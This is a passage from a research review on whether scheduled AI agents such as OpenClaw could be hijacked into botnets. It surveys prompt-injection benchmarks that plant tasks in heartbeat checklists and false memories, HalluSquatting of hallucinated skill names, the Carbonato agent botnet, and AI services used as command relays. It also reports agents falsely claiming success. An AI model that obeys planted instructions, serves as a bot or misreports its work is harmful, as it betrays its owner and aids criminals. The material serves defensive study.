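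Hardly anyone seems to turn these controls on. In April 2026 Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find on GitHub and could read 82 of the 104. None enabled the sandbox, and three limited which commands the agent could run. Of 36 files that were backups of real set-ups, 29 required a password or token to reach the agent. Their owners had thought about security, but a password or token does nothing against text the agent reads while working. People who publish their configurations may be unusual, and the sample is small. The paper calculates that finding no sandbox among 36 set-ups is compatible with a true share of nearly 10%.

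The controls are also a nuisance. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before giving up, and Embrace The Red found that basic tasks fail in the sandbox until the owner does some complicated configuration.

### Orders that outlast the attacker

Xu and colleagues studied an attacker who leaves a single piece of text and does not return, unlike AgentWorm's attacker, who stays in the conversation and keeps arguing. Their 2026 benchmark has 101 attacks across 12 everyday jobs such as handling email, booking travel and paying bills. Of these, 35 cause harm immediately, 30 plant a task in the heartbeat checklist, and 36 plant a note in long-term memory that takes effect when the user later asks for something related.

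This design separates accepting an instruction from acting on it later. The table covers the 30 heartbeat attacks and adds results for three models to those given earlier for Claude and Gemini.

| Model | Accepted the task | Carried it out in round 1 | Carried it out in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 17 | 15 |
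| Qwen3-235B | 28 | 23 | 21 |

The models varied widely in what they accepted. When an email that seemed to come from a colleague asked the agent to add a recurring task to its checklist, GLM-5 added it, while GPT-5.4 left the checklist alone and told the user why. Once they had accepted a task, the models behaved much more alike. Of the 62 accepted tasks, agents carried out 55 in the first round and 50 in the fifth. Xu and colleagues describe this as no measurable decay, which is fair for so few tasks, although the small drop is consistent with what Rehberger saw in some of his agents.

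GLM-5 accepted nine of the 36 memory attacks but carried out only four, because it tended to stop and ask the user before sending anything to an unfamiliar address. When it ran on a scheduled heartbeat, there was no user to ask, and it usually went ahead.

Xu and colleagues tried three defences on three of the models. A general warning about stored instructions cut the success rate of heartbeat attacks from 40% to 3% on GLM-5 and from 10% to zero on Claude. It had no effect on heartbeat attacks on Qwen, and the success rate of memory attacks on Qwen rose from 53% to 72%. When the researchers told agents that they could inspect and delete suspicious entries, no agent deleted any. Labelling stored text as untrusted reduced successful attacks on all three models. Almost all of these gains came from agents accepting fewer instructions, and the defences rarely stopped one that an agent had already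 accepted. Moving the memory attacks to Hermes lowered their success rate on all four models tested there, for example from 53% to 28% on Qwen and from 8% to 3% on GPT-5.4.

An agent that resists instructions from one source may accept them from another. Wang, Tu and colleagues tested a live OpenClaw agent connected to real Gmail and Stripe accounts in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026). GPT-5.4 accepted every false memory they tried to plant, whereas it had accepted three of 36 in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 88%. When the researchers ensured that the false memory was in place and then sent a related request, GPT-5.4 took the harmful action 84% of the time and Opus 4.6 60%, without asking for confirmation.

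The difference is probably due mainly to the source of the text. Xu and colleagues hid their instructions in material the agent came across while working. Wang and colleagues sent their prompts over Telegram, a channel that OpenClaw's owners use to talk to it. The two teams also used different harnesses and attacks, so the comparison is rough. But it is worrying for fetch-and-follow loops, because their owners have approved the source in advance. Someone who takes over such a source also skips the acceptance step, where the models and defences in Xu and colleagues' benchmark did most of their blocking.

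### Getting agents to fetch the wrong thing

An attacker can also wait for agents to arrive by mistake. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks an agent to download a project or install a skill by its short name. The agent needs the full address and may make one up. If many agents make up the same address, an attacker can register it. Spira and colleagues call this HalluSquatting, after the hallucinated names.

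The wrong guesses were common and predictable. Six models named the wrong owner 92% of the time when asked for the addresses of ten popular GitHub projects from 2025. They did so only 0.9% of the time for five projects from 2018 or earlier, which were presumably in their training data. In 40 requests for one of the most popular OpenClaw skills, with about 212,000 installs, the agent never found the right skill and chose the same unregistered name 38 times.

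Spira and colleagues then registered such names and put hostile instructions behind them. The full attack worked in 20% to 65% of trials with coding assistants, depending on the product, and in 40% to 100% with the personal assistants OpenClaw, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw. They ran only 20 trials per set-up for the coding assistants and ten for the personal ones. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and four out of ten with a rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

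The agents ran test scripts or sent out data, including planted fake passwords, but the study did not measure whether they would keep taking orders afterwards, so it also did not demonstrate a working botnet. It does show how an attacker could recruit many agents without knowing who owns them. Agents were much more likely to find the right project when they looked up its name first. In one set of tests, the coding assistant Cursor found it 93% of the time when it searched the web and less than 1% of the time when it did not.

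### How dependable control by prompt is

Rehberger's agents followed commands less reliably than the devices in the Mirai botnet. Some carried out only part of their heartbeat instructions, and one eventually began to ignore them altogether. Another found the hostile entry while summarising its notes for the day, some time after the attack had succeeded. In the AgentWorm experiments, agents that had accepted the worm similarly skipped the payload at 10% to 22% of restarts.

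How much this hurts an operator depends on the job. An operator who wants to steal passwords or publish spam needs only some of the agents to obey, and can make up for the rest with a larger fleet. Jobs with many steps are harder, because an agent that completes each step 80% of the time will finish a five-step order only about a third of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that agents sometimes report success when nothing has happened, so the operator may not learn which ones failed. A flood of traffic at an agreed moment would also be hard to organise, because the agents poll at different times and may skip the order.

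A larger fleet also makes the operation harder to hide, because each agent might recognise an order as hostile and warn its owner, which a camera infected with Mirai could not do. If each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing this and 1,000 agents read the order, the chance that at least one owner gets a warning is 63%. That owner could then give investigators the order, in plain language, and the address it came from.

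An operator can avoid most of these problems by using the agent only to gain initial access. Once the agent in Zenity Labs' experiment had installed Sliver, the attacker no longer needed a model to follow prompts. The unreliability of prompts therefore offers real protection only where the agent cannot install and run programs. Where it can, a hijacked agent may be the first stage of a conventional botnet. Defenders could then look for familiar malware, but they would have to remove it as well as the hostile instruction.

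### Which models the results cover

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their developers have since released successors to all three, which may well refuse more often. In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, the most cautious model accepted 1 in 30 heartbeat tasks and the least cautious accepted 28 in 30, so training can make a large difference. An attack rate measured on Qwen or Minimax is therefore not a reliable estimate for the best models on sale today.

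Low scores on a fixed set of attacks can mislead. Xu and colleagues wrote their attacks in advance, while Rehberger kept adjusting his until they worked on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also accepted the wrong skill name in eight of Spira and colleagues' ten trials, and carried out the hostile instructions in all eight.

Many agents don't run on the best model. Four of the five models in the AgentWorm study were among the ten most used with OpenClaw on the model marketplace OpenRouter in March 2026. Owners often run heartbeats on a cheaper model to save money, but Rehberger recommends running them less often instead.

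## How many agents could be reached, and what has happened so far

The laboratory experiments measured what share of agents obey a hostile instruction. The damage also depends on how many agents an attacker can reach, and the best evidence for that number comes from a harmless campaign on Moltbook.

### A thousand addresses in under a week

Zenity Labs wanted to know how many agents were really active on Moltbook and whether a stranger could get them to act. Its researchers published posts linking to a web page they ran, which recorded each visitor's internet address.

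The first post, written by hand, drew five upvotes, several comments and a few visits. When the same post went up again, Moltbook suspended the account for 24 hours because the site bans duplicates. A reworded version got no upvotes or comments.

Timing may explain the difference, since spam buried ordinary posts so quickly. New posts couldn't avoid this by getting onto the list of popular posts, because the same posts had filled it for weeks. Zenity Labs estimated that a new post would need about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top ten. A new account could publish only once every two hours on its first day, and once every 30 minutes after that.

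These limits made trial and error difficult on the live site, so the researchers tested posts in a laboratory. They saved a copy of the newest posts, replaced one with their own and had test agents read the result. The agents, running on GPT-5.2 and on Claude Sonnet and Opus models, largely ignored simple injections and skipped or downvoted anything that looked like spam. Posts that resembled ordinary forum discussion worked better. The researchers then automated the campaign on Moltbook, using several accounts and varying the text.

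In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. The United States had the most addresses, with 468, followed by Germany with 72. Other agents began publishing their own versions of the posts.

### What a visit shows

An agent that followed the link had acted on a stranger's post. But agents routinely open web pages, and these visits don't show how many of them would have run a program or sent out a password. Zenity Labs also couldn't count the agents that read a post and ignored the link, so the campaign gives no success rate to compare with the laboratory figures.

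Some of the visitors may not have been agents. Anyone can read Moltbook, and a person or a search engine's crawler could have followed the same links. Zenity Labs says it recorded only requests from agents, but does not explain how it told agents apart from other visitors.

Zenity Labs calls its count a lower bound on the number of active agents because each post was visible so briefly. An agent could easily miss a single post, but it was less likely to miss every post in a week. If the campaign kept a post in view for five minutes of every half hour, and an agent read the newest posts at six random times a day, the agent would have a two-thirds chance of seeing at least one post within a day and would almost certainly see one within five days. Most of the agents missing from the count may therefore have seen a post and not followed the link, though someone who controlled Moltbook's heartbeat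 file could still reach them.

Zenity Labs refers to more than 1,000 agents in its summary but "hundreds" in its conclusion. It doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that it counted addresses, and one agent can use several.

### Why addresses are a poor count of machines

The standard example of this error is Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins from Windows computers. Torpig's bots calculated which domain name to contact next, and in early 2009 a group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, registered some of those domains before the criminals did. For ten days the bots reported to the researchers instead. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes the takeover.

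Each bot sent an identifier that stayed the same when its address changed, so the researchers could count machines as well as addresses. They found about 1.2 million addresses but only about 183,000 machines, or nearly seven addresses per machine. Many internet providers give home customers a new address whenever they reconnect, so counting addresses alone can count the same machine many times.

Counts of exposed servers become less accurate the longer they run. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports daily scans for exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using language models on one's own hardware. Over a year, the scans found 152,137 different addresses. The study counts each address as a server, so a server that changed address twice is counted three times. The total also includes servers that shut down long before the year ended.

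Agents on home connections have the same problem. An agent that gets a new address every day could look like seven agents in a week, and an agent on a laptop might use a different address at home, at work and on a train. An agent on a rented server is more likely to keep its address.

Counting addresses could also understate the number of agents, because a single address in Zenity Labs' results could represent several. Computers behind one office router usually share a public address, and an owner can run many agents on one machine. Moltbook's database held an average of 88 registered agents per owner.

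At most about 1,600 agents followed the links, since there were only 1,600 visits. The number could be as low as 150 if the agents changed addresses as often as Torpig's bots did, but each agent would then have followed about ten links. "Hundreds" is therefore a fair description.

Meta, which operates Moltbook, could produce a much better figure. Agents identify themselves with a token when they fetch their personal feed, so Meta could count active tokens as the Torpig researchers counted identifiers. This would still count accounts rather than owners, but it would exclude the many registered agents that never check in.

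### How many OpenClaw agents there are

Most published counts of OpenClaw come from internet scans, which look for control panels that accept connections from outside. SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, found 40,214 of them on 28,663 IP addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the scan on 9 February and said the addresses were in 76 countries.

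The total is the number of control panels that answered a scan. It does not come from telemetry, the reports that running agents send to their developer. It is close to the 40,000 agents that Zhang and colleagues assumed in their projection of a worm epidemic.

The largest figure, almost half a million instances, comes from Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks. Maor searched data from Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, during an interview with VentureBeat on 24 March, and said the same check had shown 230,000 a week earlier. But on 31 March, CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, found only 63,070 in Censys data.

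Seven out of eight instances are unlikely to have disappeared in a week. CyberDesserts counted only services that Censys had identified as OpenClaw and had scanned within about a day. VentureBeat does not give Maor's search terms, but a looser search could have included old records or other programs that use the same port. The lower figure is more reliable because CyberDesserts published its query.

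| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | End of January | Agents registered on Moltbook, whether or not they ever ran | Wiz |
| About 17,000 | End of January | Human owners in Moltbook's database | Wiz |
| Over 1,000 | Mid-February at the earliest | Addresses that followed a link on Moltbook | Zenity Labs |
| 40,214 | Early February | OpenClaw control panels open to the internet | Infosecurity Magazine |
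| 135,000 | February | The same, at SecurityScorecard's peak | CyberDesserts |
| Almost 500,000 | 24 March | Results of a Censys search with unpublished terms | VentureBeat |
| 63,070 | 31 March | Recently confirmed OpenClaw services in Censys data | CyberDesserts |

Scans count the agents that an attacker might break into directly, so none of these figures measures the number of agents in a fetch-and-follow loop. Such a loop needs only outgoing connections, so an agent behind a home router can check Moltbook every half hour without ever appearing in a scan. Conversely, an exposed agent may fetch nothing because its heartbeat checklist is empty.

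A fall in exposure can therefore be misleading. CyberDesserts concludes that the number of exposed instances fell by 53% between February and the end of March, as owners closed ports and changed their settings. Some of that drop may reflect differences between SecurityScorecard's scanner and Censys's. As CyberDesserts points out, closing a port also hides an agent from scans but leaves its permissions unchanged. The agent's heartbeat would continue too.

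Secondary sources sometimes blur these categories. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 500,000 running OpenClaw instances as of April and about 500,000 internet-facing ones in late March. If both figures were right, nearly every OpenClaw agent would have been reachable from the internet. The paper also lists more than three million monthly users, which suggests that many agents were not visible to internet scans. More than 50 projects derived from or inspired by OpenClaw appeared within three months of its breakthrough, and a scan for OpenClaw may miss those too.

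These counts are at least eight months old. SecurityScorecard runs a dashboard updated every 15 minutes, according to *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*. But a live count of exposed control panels would still leave out agents that only make outgoing connections.

### Popular skills as shared instruction sources

A popular skill could give one publisher influence over many agents that have never visited Moltbook. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) took repeated snapshots of the ClawHub skill marketplace. They counted 65,175 listings on 22 June 2026, nearly double the 33,399 they reconstructed for March, and 68,096 by mid-July. Growth had already slowed by June, since 63% of the skills listed then dated from March and April.

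The top 10% of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads, averaging about eight times as many downloads per skill as the rest. But that group contains about 6,500 skills, so an attacker could not reach half of all downloads by taking over a handful of publishers. The danger lies in the most popular individual skills. The popular skill that agents could not find in Spira and colleagues' experiment had about 212,000 installs, several times the number of exposed agents that CyberDesserts confirmed.

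Download counts do not show how many agents use a skill, as Xiong and Zhang stress, and criminals can inflate them. Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* describes attackers who used botnets to fake downloads and push malicious skills into ClawHub's top-rated section. A publisher can keep instructing agents through a skill only if the agents return to text the publisher can change, either in a remote file or through updates. Xiong and Zhang did not measure how many skills work this way.

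They did find signs of privileged actions, such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials, in the text of 85% of the skills they could read. Their detector mainly matched word patterns, so this figure reflects what is written in the skills, not what agents do with them. Skills also get little review, with 78% of all listings having neither a star nor a comment.

That leaves much of the checking to automated scanners. ClawHub listings show results from three scanners. One is based on a language model, one analyses code without running it, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the results of many antivirus products. Their results differed for 23,702 of the 61,990 skills all three covered.

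To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers with software security experience examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They eventually agreed that 69 needed human attention. Xiong and Zhang then calculated each scanner's sensitivity, the share of such skills it caught, weighting the sample to represent the 276 skills they had drawn it from. The best scanner caught 61% and the worst 22%.

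These rates may not hold for the whole marketplace. The reviewers flagged any skill that deserved a closer look, not only malware, so a malware scanner would miss some of them by design. Xiong and Zhang also needed an exact copy of each skill's files, and their archive ended in March, so they tested only skills whose current version matched the March copy. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about skills that pass a first scan and become malicious in a later update, which is the most important case for an instruction source.

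### Malicious skills and hijacked servers

Criminals attacked OpenClaw's users through ClawHub almost immediately. In the ClawHavoc campaign, they uploaded hundreds of skills that posed as useful additions such as cryptocurrency tools and software updaters. In its first audit, the security company Koi found that 341 of 2,857 skills were malicious. The total reached 824 by mid-February, according to VentureBeat, and Li and colleagues give a later figure of 1,184. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills in June, including two that delivered password-stealing malware to Macs.

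According to Trellix, an agent that read the instructions in a ClawHavoc skill told its owner that it could not continue without an extra tool. The tool was fake, and installing it infected the owner's computer with ordinary malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys. The malware also copied information from the agent's heartbeat checklist, but Trellix does not report that it added orders there. The campaign shows that criminals can reach owners through ClawHub and use agents to deceive them, but not that anyone directed the agents afterwards.

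Other criminals targeted the assistants themselves. In February 2026, someone offered access to the computer of a British company's chief executive for $25,000 in cryptocurrency. Simonovich (2026), who found the advertisement for Cato Networks, argues that the main attraction was the executive's OpenClaw assistant, which held private conversations, company databases and keys to other services. A buyer could have read the assistant's files and used the assistant itself, but the offer covered only one machine, which the seller already controlled.

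DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* comes closer to describing a fleet of hijacked servers. DataDome, which protects websites from automated traffic, used internet scans to identify OpenClaw servers and then looked for them in its customers' traffic. It found servers around the world that copied prices and product listings and attempted account takeovers and payment fraud, mostly on travel and retail sites. DataDome concludes that criminals had broken into servers that their owners had left without a password.

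The traffic is good evidence of abuse but much weaker evidence of hijacking. DataDome doesn't say how many servers there were or how orders reached them. Most were cheap rented machines, and DataDome notes that OpenClaw appeals to criminals who want disposable servers, so some of the "compromised" agents may have belonged to the people misusing them. Criminals who did break in through an open control panel could give orders there directly, so they had no need to change a heartbeat.

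McKerchar, the security chief at Sophos, says in *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* that criminals were discussing how to use OpenClaw skills in botnet campaigns. These discussions show interest in the idea but don't show that anyone has carried it out.

### Attackers who run their own AI

In several other cases, an attacker used AI without taking over anybody's assistant. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes one, based on 200 session logs from March and April 2026. A criminal used Google's Gemini CLI, a programming agent, to run a botnet. The criminal typed requests in Russian, and the agent set up the command server, fixed faults and sent orders to the bots. It moved the operation to a new server in six minutes.

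The botnet consisted of eight computers at a dental clinic, all running conventional malware. The AI agent worked for the operator, and the infected machines didn't interpret any prompts. The case shows that AI can make a botnet much easier to run and rebuild, but it doesn't show whether scheduled agents make good bots.

Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes a more ambitious design. Symantec had set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's agent tried to use the decoy as its language model and revealed its complete instructions in the process. The instructions included about 74 tools, some for managing botnets, and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

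The agent searched for models that other people pay for, which give an attacker free computing power and some anonymity. In this scheme, the attacker uses a hijacked model for reasoning but doesn't get access to its owner's files or accounts. The decoy never carried out the agent's commands, so Symantec's evidence shows what the attackers had built but not how well it worked.

The Hermes agent has become a common tool for such attackers. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) describes a French-speaking operator who gave a Hermes agent 1,801 orders over nine days in November. The agent attacked more than 50 targets and stole an insurer's customer database. It took its orders from the person who had set it up, who apparently had little technical skill.

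### Carbonato, a botnet of agents

One criminal botnet uses AI agents as its bots. In August 2026 the security company ThreatDown found an online software repository that the botnet's operators had left open to the public. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) reconstructs the botnet from the repository's contents.

Carbonato breaks into servers through Docker, a widely used system for running programs in containers, when the owner has left Docker's remote access open without a password. It then installs an unmodified copy of Hermes and replaces the file that defines the agent's character with instructions to carry out tasks received over the messaging app Telegram, keep access to the machine, and collect credentials, especially keys for AI services.

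According to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026), the operator types a task, a language model writes the commands, and the agent runs them and returns the results. An infected server also scans neighbouring networks every five minutes for more servers to infect. The operators don't have to rely on the model for anything essential, because conventional scripts spread the malware and restore it if someone deletes it, and a separate remote connection lets them in without the agent.

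Carbonato shows that criminals now consider plain-language orders to agents practical enough to build into a botnet. In July, MITRE's catalogue still rated this technique as only demonstrated, and MITRE would have reason to reconsider that rating. But the operators brought their own agents to machines they had already broken into. They did not take over agents that the owners had installed, and they did not need an instruction source that the owners trusted. ThreatDown's main evidence is a collection of the operators' tools, which shows more about how the botnet works than about how large it is.

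### No confirmed takeover of a scheduled fleet

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal directing a fleet of other people's agents through their scheduled loops. The closest known event is Zenity Labs' campaign, in which researchers only asked agents to visit a page. *Thousands of OpenAI Agents Quietly Turned an Abandoned Wiki Into Their Coordination* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used an old German wiki as a shared noticeboard between May and July, but it mentions no outside operator.

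Criminals might not have bothered with this method because exposed servers and fake skills already give them passwords and full control of machines, and depend less on what a model decides to do. Another possible reason is that Moltbook's active population seems to have been far smaller than its 1.5 million registrations.

But the absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. Investigators learned about Carbonato because its operators left their software store open, and they learned about the French-speaking attacker through a similar mistake. A hijacked heartbeat could be harder to discover, because few owners have reason to read the session transcripts that would record it.

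## What botnets run through social media and other public services teach

No one has confirmed a takeover of a scheduled agent fleet, but ordinary malware has received commands through public websites since at least 2009. Researchers have recorded how operators set up these channels, how long the channels lasted and how quickly the websites' owners closed them. Much of what they found applies to agents that poll a forum or a shared file.

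### A botnet on Twitter

Goodin (2009) reported in *Twitter transformed into botnet command channel* that on 13 August 2009 Jose Nazario, who managed security research at the network company Arbor Networks, came across a Twitter account that was helping to run a botnet. The account, upd4t3, posted single lines of what looked like gibberish but were web links in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols that anyone can reverse. Infected computers read the posts, decoded the links and downloaded malware from them. Robertson (2009), in *Hacker used Twitter to control infected PCs*, put the botnet at a couple of hundred PCs, mostly in Brazil. Peters (2009) called it the first known case of an operator using a micro-blog to pass on commands.

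Twitter soon suspended the account. SonicWall's *New Botnet controlled via Twitter* (2009) adds that the operator had also used the social sites Jaiku and Tumblr, which suspended the operator's accounts too.

A year later, Kartaltepe, Morales and colleagues (2010), in *Social Network-Based Botnet Command-and-Control*, ran a sample of the malware. Because the Twitter account no longer existed, they pointed the sample at their own server, which imitated the account. The bot fetched the account's feed, decoded a shortened link and followed it to a compressed file on another server. It unpacked the file and ran the program inside, which collected information about the user and tried to contact a Brazilian bank.

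The posts therefore contained only an address, and the operator could switch the malware to a new server by posting a new link. Later malware used the same trick. Unit 42's *Comnie Continues to Target Organizations in East Asia* describes malware called Comnie, which looked up information about its command servers on blogs and sites such as GitHub.

Kartaltepe and colleagues also tested how the bot handled failures. If it couldn't read the Twitter feed, it tried the Jaiku account. If that failed too, it looked up an unregistered domain name and then became inactive. When the researchers put plain sentences and ordinary links in the feed, the bot fetched them but took no action.

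### Why operators chose public services

Twitter's main attraction was its reputation. "This appears as legitimate traffic to a legitimate Web site," Nazario told InternetNews.com, in remarks that Datamation carried. Arbor Networks warned that such traffic could get through a company's firewall. A few extra requests to Twitter are hard to notice on a network where many people use it. The operator also got free hosting and a feed that bots could read automatically.

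Encryption has since made these channels harder to inspect. The 2009 botnet used unencrypted web connections, so a network administrator could have read the posts in transit. Kartaltepe and colleagues predicted in their conference slides that later bots would use encrypted connections. Most large websites now require them, so an administrator can usually see which site a computer contacts but not which account it reads.

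Operators could also replace lost accounts easily. According to eWeek's *Twitter Botnet Do-It-Yourself Tool Surfaces*, by May 2010 criminals had a kit that produced a working bot after the user typed in the name of a Twitter account for it to follow. In the Koobface botnet, which spread through social networks, the infected computers created new accounts themselves. According to *The Koobface Botnet and the Rise of Social Malware*, the defences on Facebook and Twitter recognised only 27% of its threats and took four days on average to respond.

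The operator, however, depended on companies that could close the account at any time. Kartaltepe and colleagues considered the 2009 botnet easy to dismantle once it was found, because its bots took commands from one account on two sites.

Using social networks for command and control was still rare in July 2010, as Prince (2010) noted in *How Attackers Use Social Networks for Command and Control Operations*, but it became more common. The security company Recorded Future later found that at least a quarter of more than 400 malware families had abused legitimate web services over two years, according to SC Media's *Web services increasingly leveraged in malware attacks*.

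### Checking the posts and checking the programs

Kartaltepe and colleagues built two detectors, one for the social network and one for the user's computer. The first checked each new post before the site displayed it. The team collected 4,000 ordinary messages from 200 Twitter accounts and made 400 short bot commands, which they encrypted and encoded. They used 70% of the messages to train a decision tree, a program that sorts items through a series of simple tests, and tested it on the rest.

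The decision tree used only the number of spaces in a message and the lengths of its longest and shortest words. It made no mistakes on standard encodings. When the team altered the encoding, error rates rose as high as 12.5%, and accuracy dropped much further when they also mixed the commands with ordinary words. The team accepted that the method would miss a command disguised as natural language.

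The detector handled 500 messages a second, which was fast enough to sample every Twitter account daily. Twitter then had about 15 million users, and the team calculated that checking one message per account per day, plus the first three from each new account, would require about 174 checks a second.

The detector on the user's computer watched how programs behaved. To be flagged, a program had to contact social networks and either process encoded text or download suspicious files. It also had to either run without a window or user input, or have a doubtful origin, meaning that it had no valid digital signature and either copied itself or inserted code into other programs.

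The team tested the detector on 18 browsers, feed readers and Twitter clients, four conventional bots, Nazario's bot, and an improved version of Nazario's bot that they had written. It flagged only the last two, as intended. But two examples, one of them made by the researchers, can't show how well it would detect other people's bots. Kartaltepe and colleagues also warned that it would miss a bot that downloaded text and ran it as a script.

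Few researchers have studied how to detect botnets that run through public services. The systematic review *Abuse of Cloud-Based and Public Legitimate Services as Command-and-Control (C&C) Infrastructure* covers 91 studies, only seven of which deal with detection.

### How long the orders stay up

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao, Fuller and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) measured the problem on a larger scale. Old malware is hard to study because the accounts it used have often disappeared, and the program stops when it can't reach them. The team's tool, Marsea, feeds the program invented replies to keep it running and records what it would do with the content it requested. On 20 samples that the researchers had also analysed by hand, Marsea found 40 of the 43 ways the malware abused public services, compared with five found by simply running the samples.

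Among 3,000 random samples of Windows malware, 1,000 from each year from 2020 to 2022, the number that communicated only with public services rose from 53 in 2020 to 173 in 2022. Most malware still used its operators' own servers, and only 35 samples across the three years used both those servers and public services.

The team then added 7,000 samples that the security company Netskope suspected of abusing public services. Of the full 10,000 samples, they confirmed that 893 abused public services. These belonged to 97 malware families and used 29 services. Some fetched commands or looked up the address of another server, and others downloaded programs or sent back stolen data. About a third of the samples Netskope suspected had contacted a well-known site only to check that the internet connection worked, so contact with a public service is weak evidence of abuse, even when the program is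 known malware.

Yao and colleagues found 129 files, posts and accounts that were still online and in use by malware. On average, an item had existed for 253 days when someone first sent VirusTotal the malware that used it. GitHub and Dropbox, with average delays of 583 and 813 days, account for nearly three-quarters of the total delay, while Google Drive and Discord averaged 59 and 51 days. Some of the delay may be idle time, because an operator can create an account long before using it.

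When the team reported all 129 items, the companies responded very differently. The table covers the five that received the most reports.

| Company | Items reported | Items removed | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 42 | 11 | 138 days |
| GitHub | 27 | 1 | 103 days |
| Discord | 21 | 17 | 2 days |
| Pastebin | 13 | 13 | 1 day |
| Dropbox | 10 | 10 | 11 days |

By the time of the paper, the companies had removed 65 of the 129 items. Google and GitHub had removed 12 of 69, and the others 53 of 60, so the largest hosts were the slowest, at least for these reports. Google gave the researchers no way to attach their evidence. The overall share removed later rose to 79.8%, according to Georgia Tech (2023), where most of the team worked.

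One report can lead to the removal of many posts. Starting from a single post on Pastebin, a text-sharing site, the team found 46 others by the same user, one of which led to a second user with 30 more. Pastebin removed them all. But operators also come back, and Yao and colleagues found four cases in which malware had moved to a new account, sometimes on a different service. The account name changed every time, but the content or its format stayed the same, so they recommended that companies share information about malicious content as well as account names.

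The paper's estimate of up to 909,788 victims is much less reliable, as the paper acknowledges. Almost all of that number comes from views of five Pastebin posts, and a bot adds a view each time it polls a page. One bot checking every half hour would add 17,520 views in a year, so about 45 bots could produce the most popular post's 793,381 views in that time.

### AI services as mailboxes, relays and advisers

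In July 2025 Microsoft found malware that used OpenAI much as the earlier bots had used Twitter (Microsoft, 2025). It was responding to an intrusion in which attackers had spent several months inside an organisation's systems, apparently to spy. The malware, which Microsoft named SesameOp, logged in to an OpenAI account through the Assistants API, a developer service for building custom assistants. The account held either an instruction to wait or an encrypted command. SesameOp fetched and deleted each command, ran it, and posted the encrypted result to the same account.

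SesameOp used the account to relay commands, and no language model read them. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI disabled the key and the account. Microsoft also published a search that administrators can run to list which programs on their computers contact OpenAI's API, and on how many days. An unfamiliar program on that list is worth investigating.

Check Point Research's *AI in the Middle* (2026) demonstrates a relay that has no key or account to disable. In the laboratory, a program on a test machine used the public web versions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot without logging in. The assistants fetched a page the researchers controlled and returned its contents, which included a command. Data from the machine reached the researchers by the same route. Anyone watching the network would have seen only traffic between the machine and a popular assistant.

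Check Point Research reported the technique to Microsoft and xAI, which makes Grok. Such a relay still depends on a website the attacker runs. Once investigators find the malware and learn the site's address, an AI company can stop its assistant from fetching the page, or require users to log in before the assistant will browse for them.

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program that acts on the advice of commercial AI models instead of an operator's orders. Talos, Cisco's security research group, found it through a project for tracking malware that uses AI, and has released the project's tools as open source. The program can consult DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini. Each model votes on the next action from a restricted set of choices, and the program carries out the winning action. It is designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets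 without further commands from a person.

Talos worked this out mainly by reading the code. The public copy contained placeholder keys, so the researchers never saw the whole system run. They also have no confirmation that anyone has used it in an attack. Signs in the program link its developer to posts on criminal forums about stolen payment cards.

CLOSEDQUORUM receives no operator's messages that defenders could intercept, but it needs working accounts with AI companies. Neely (2026) points out in *When command and control moves into model APIs* that those companies may hold records of the requests, and that refusals, usage limits and account closures can interrupt the program. Losing one account would not stop the program, because it can continue if one of the services is unavailable. Nazario's bot had a similar backup, its second account on Jaiku.

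### What carries over to agent loops

Blocking an entire site is often impractical. A company that blocks GitHub to stop one malicious file also cuts off its own programmers. The same problem arises when an agent gets its instructions from a file on GitHub or a shared online document. Moltbook is easier to block because few businesses need it, but blocking it on a company network won't protect an agent on an employee's home network.

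The company that hosts the orders can still see and delete them. Meta can search every post on Moltbook and use login tokens to work out which agents fetched each one. But the services in Yao and colleagues' study responded far too slowly for agents, with even Pastebin taking a day on average. Removing a hostile heartbeat file after a day would prevent further orders, but every active agent would already have fetched the first one.

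Deleting an ordinary Moltbook post after a day would achieve even less, because newer posts would have pushed it out of view within minutes. Kartaltepe and colleagues suggest checking posts before the site displays them. That suits Moltbook better than waiting for complaints, if a detector can recognise botnet commands.

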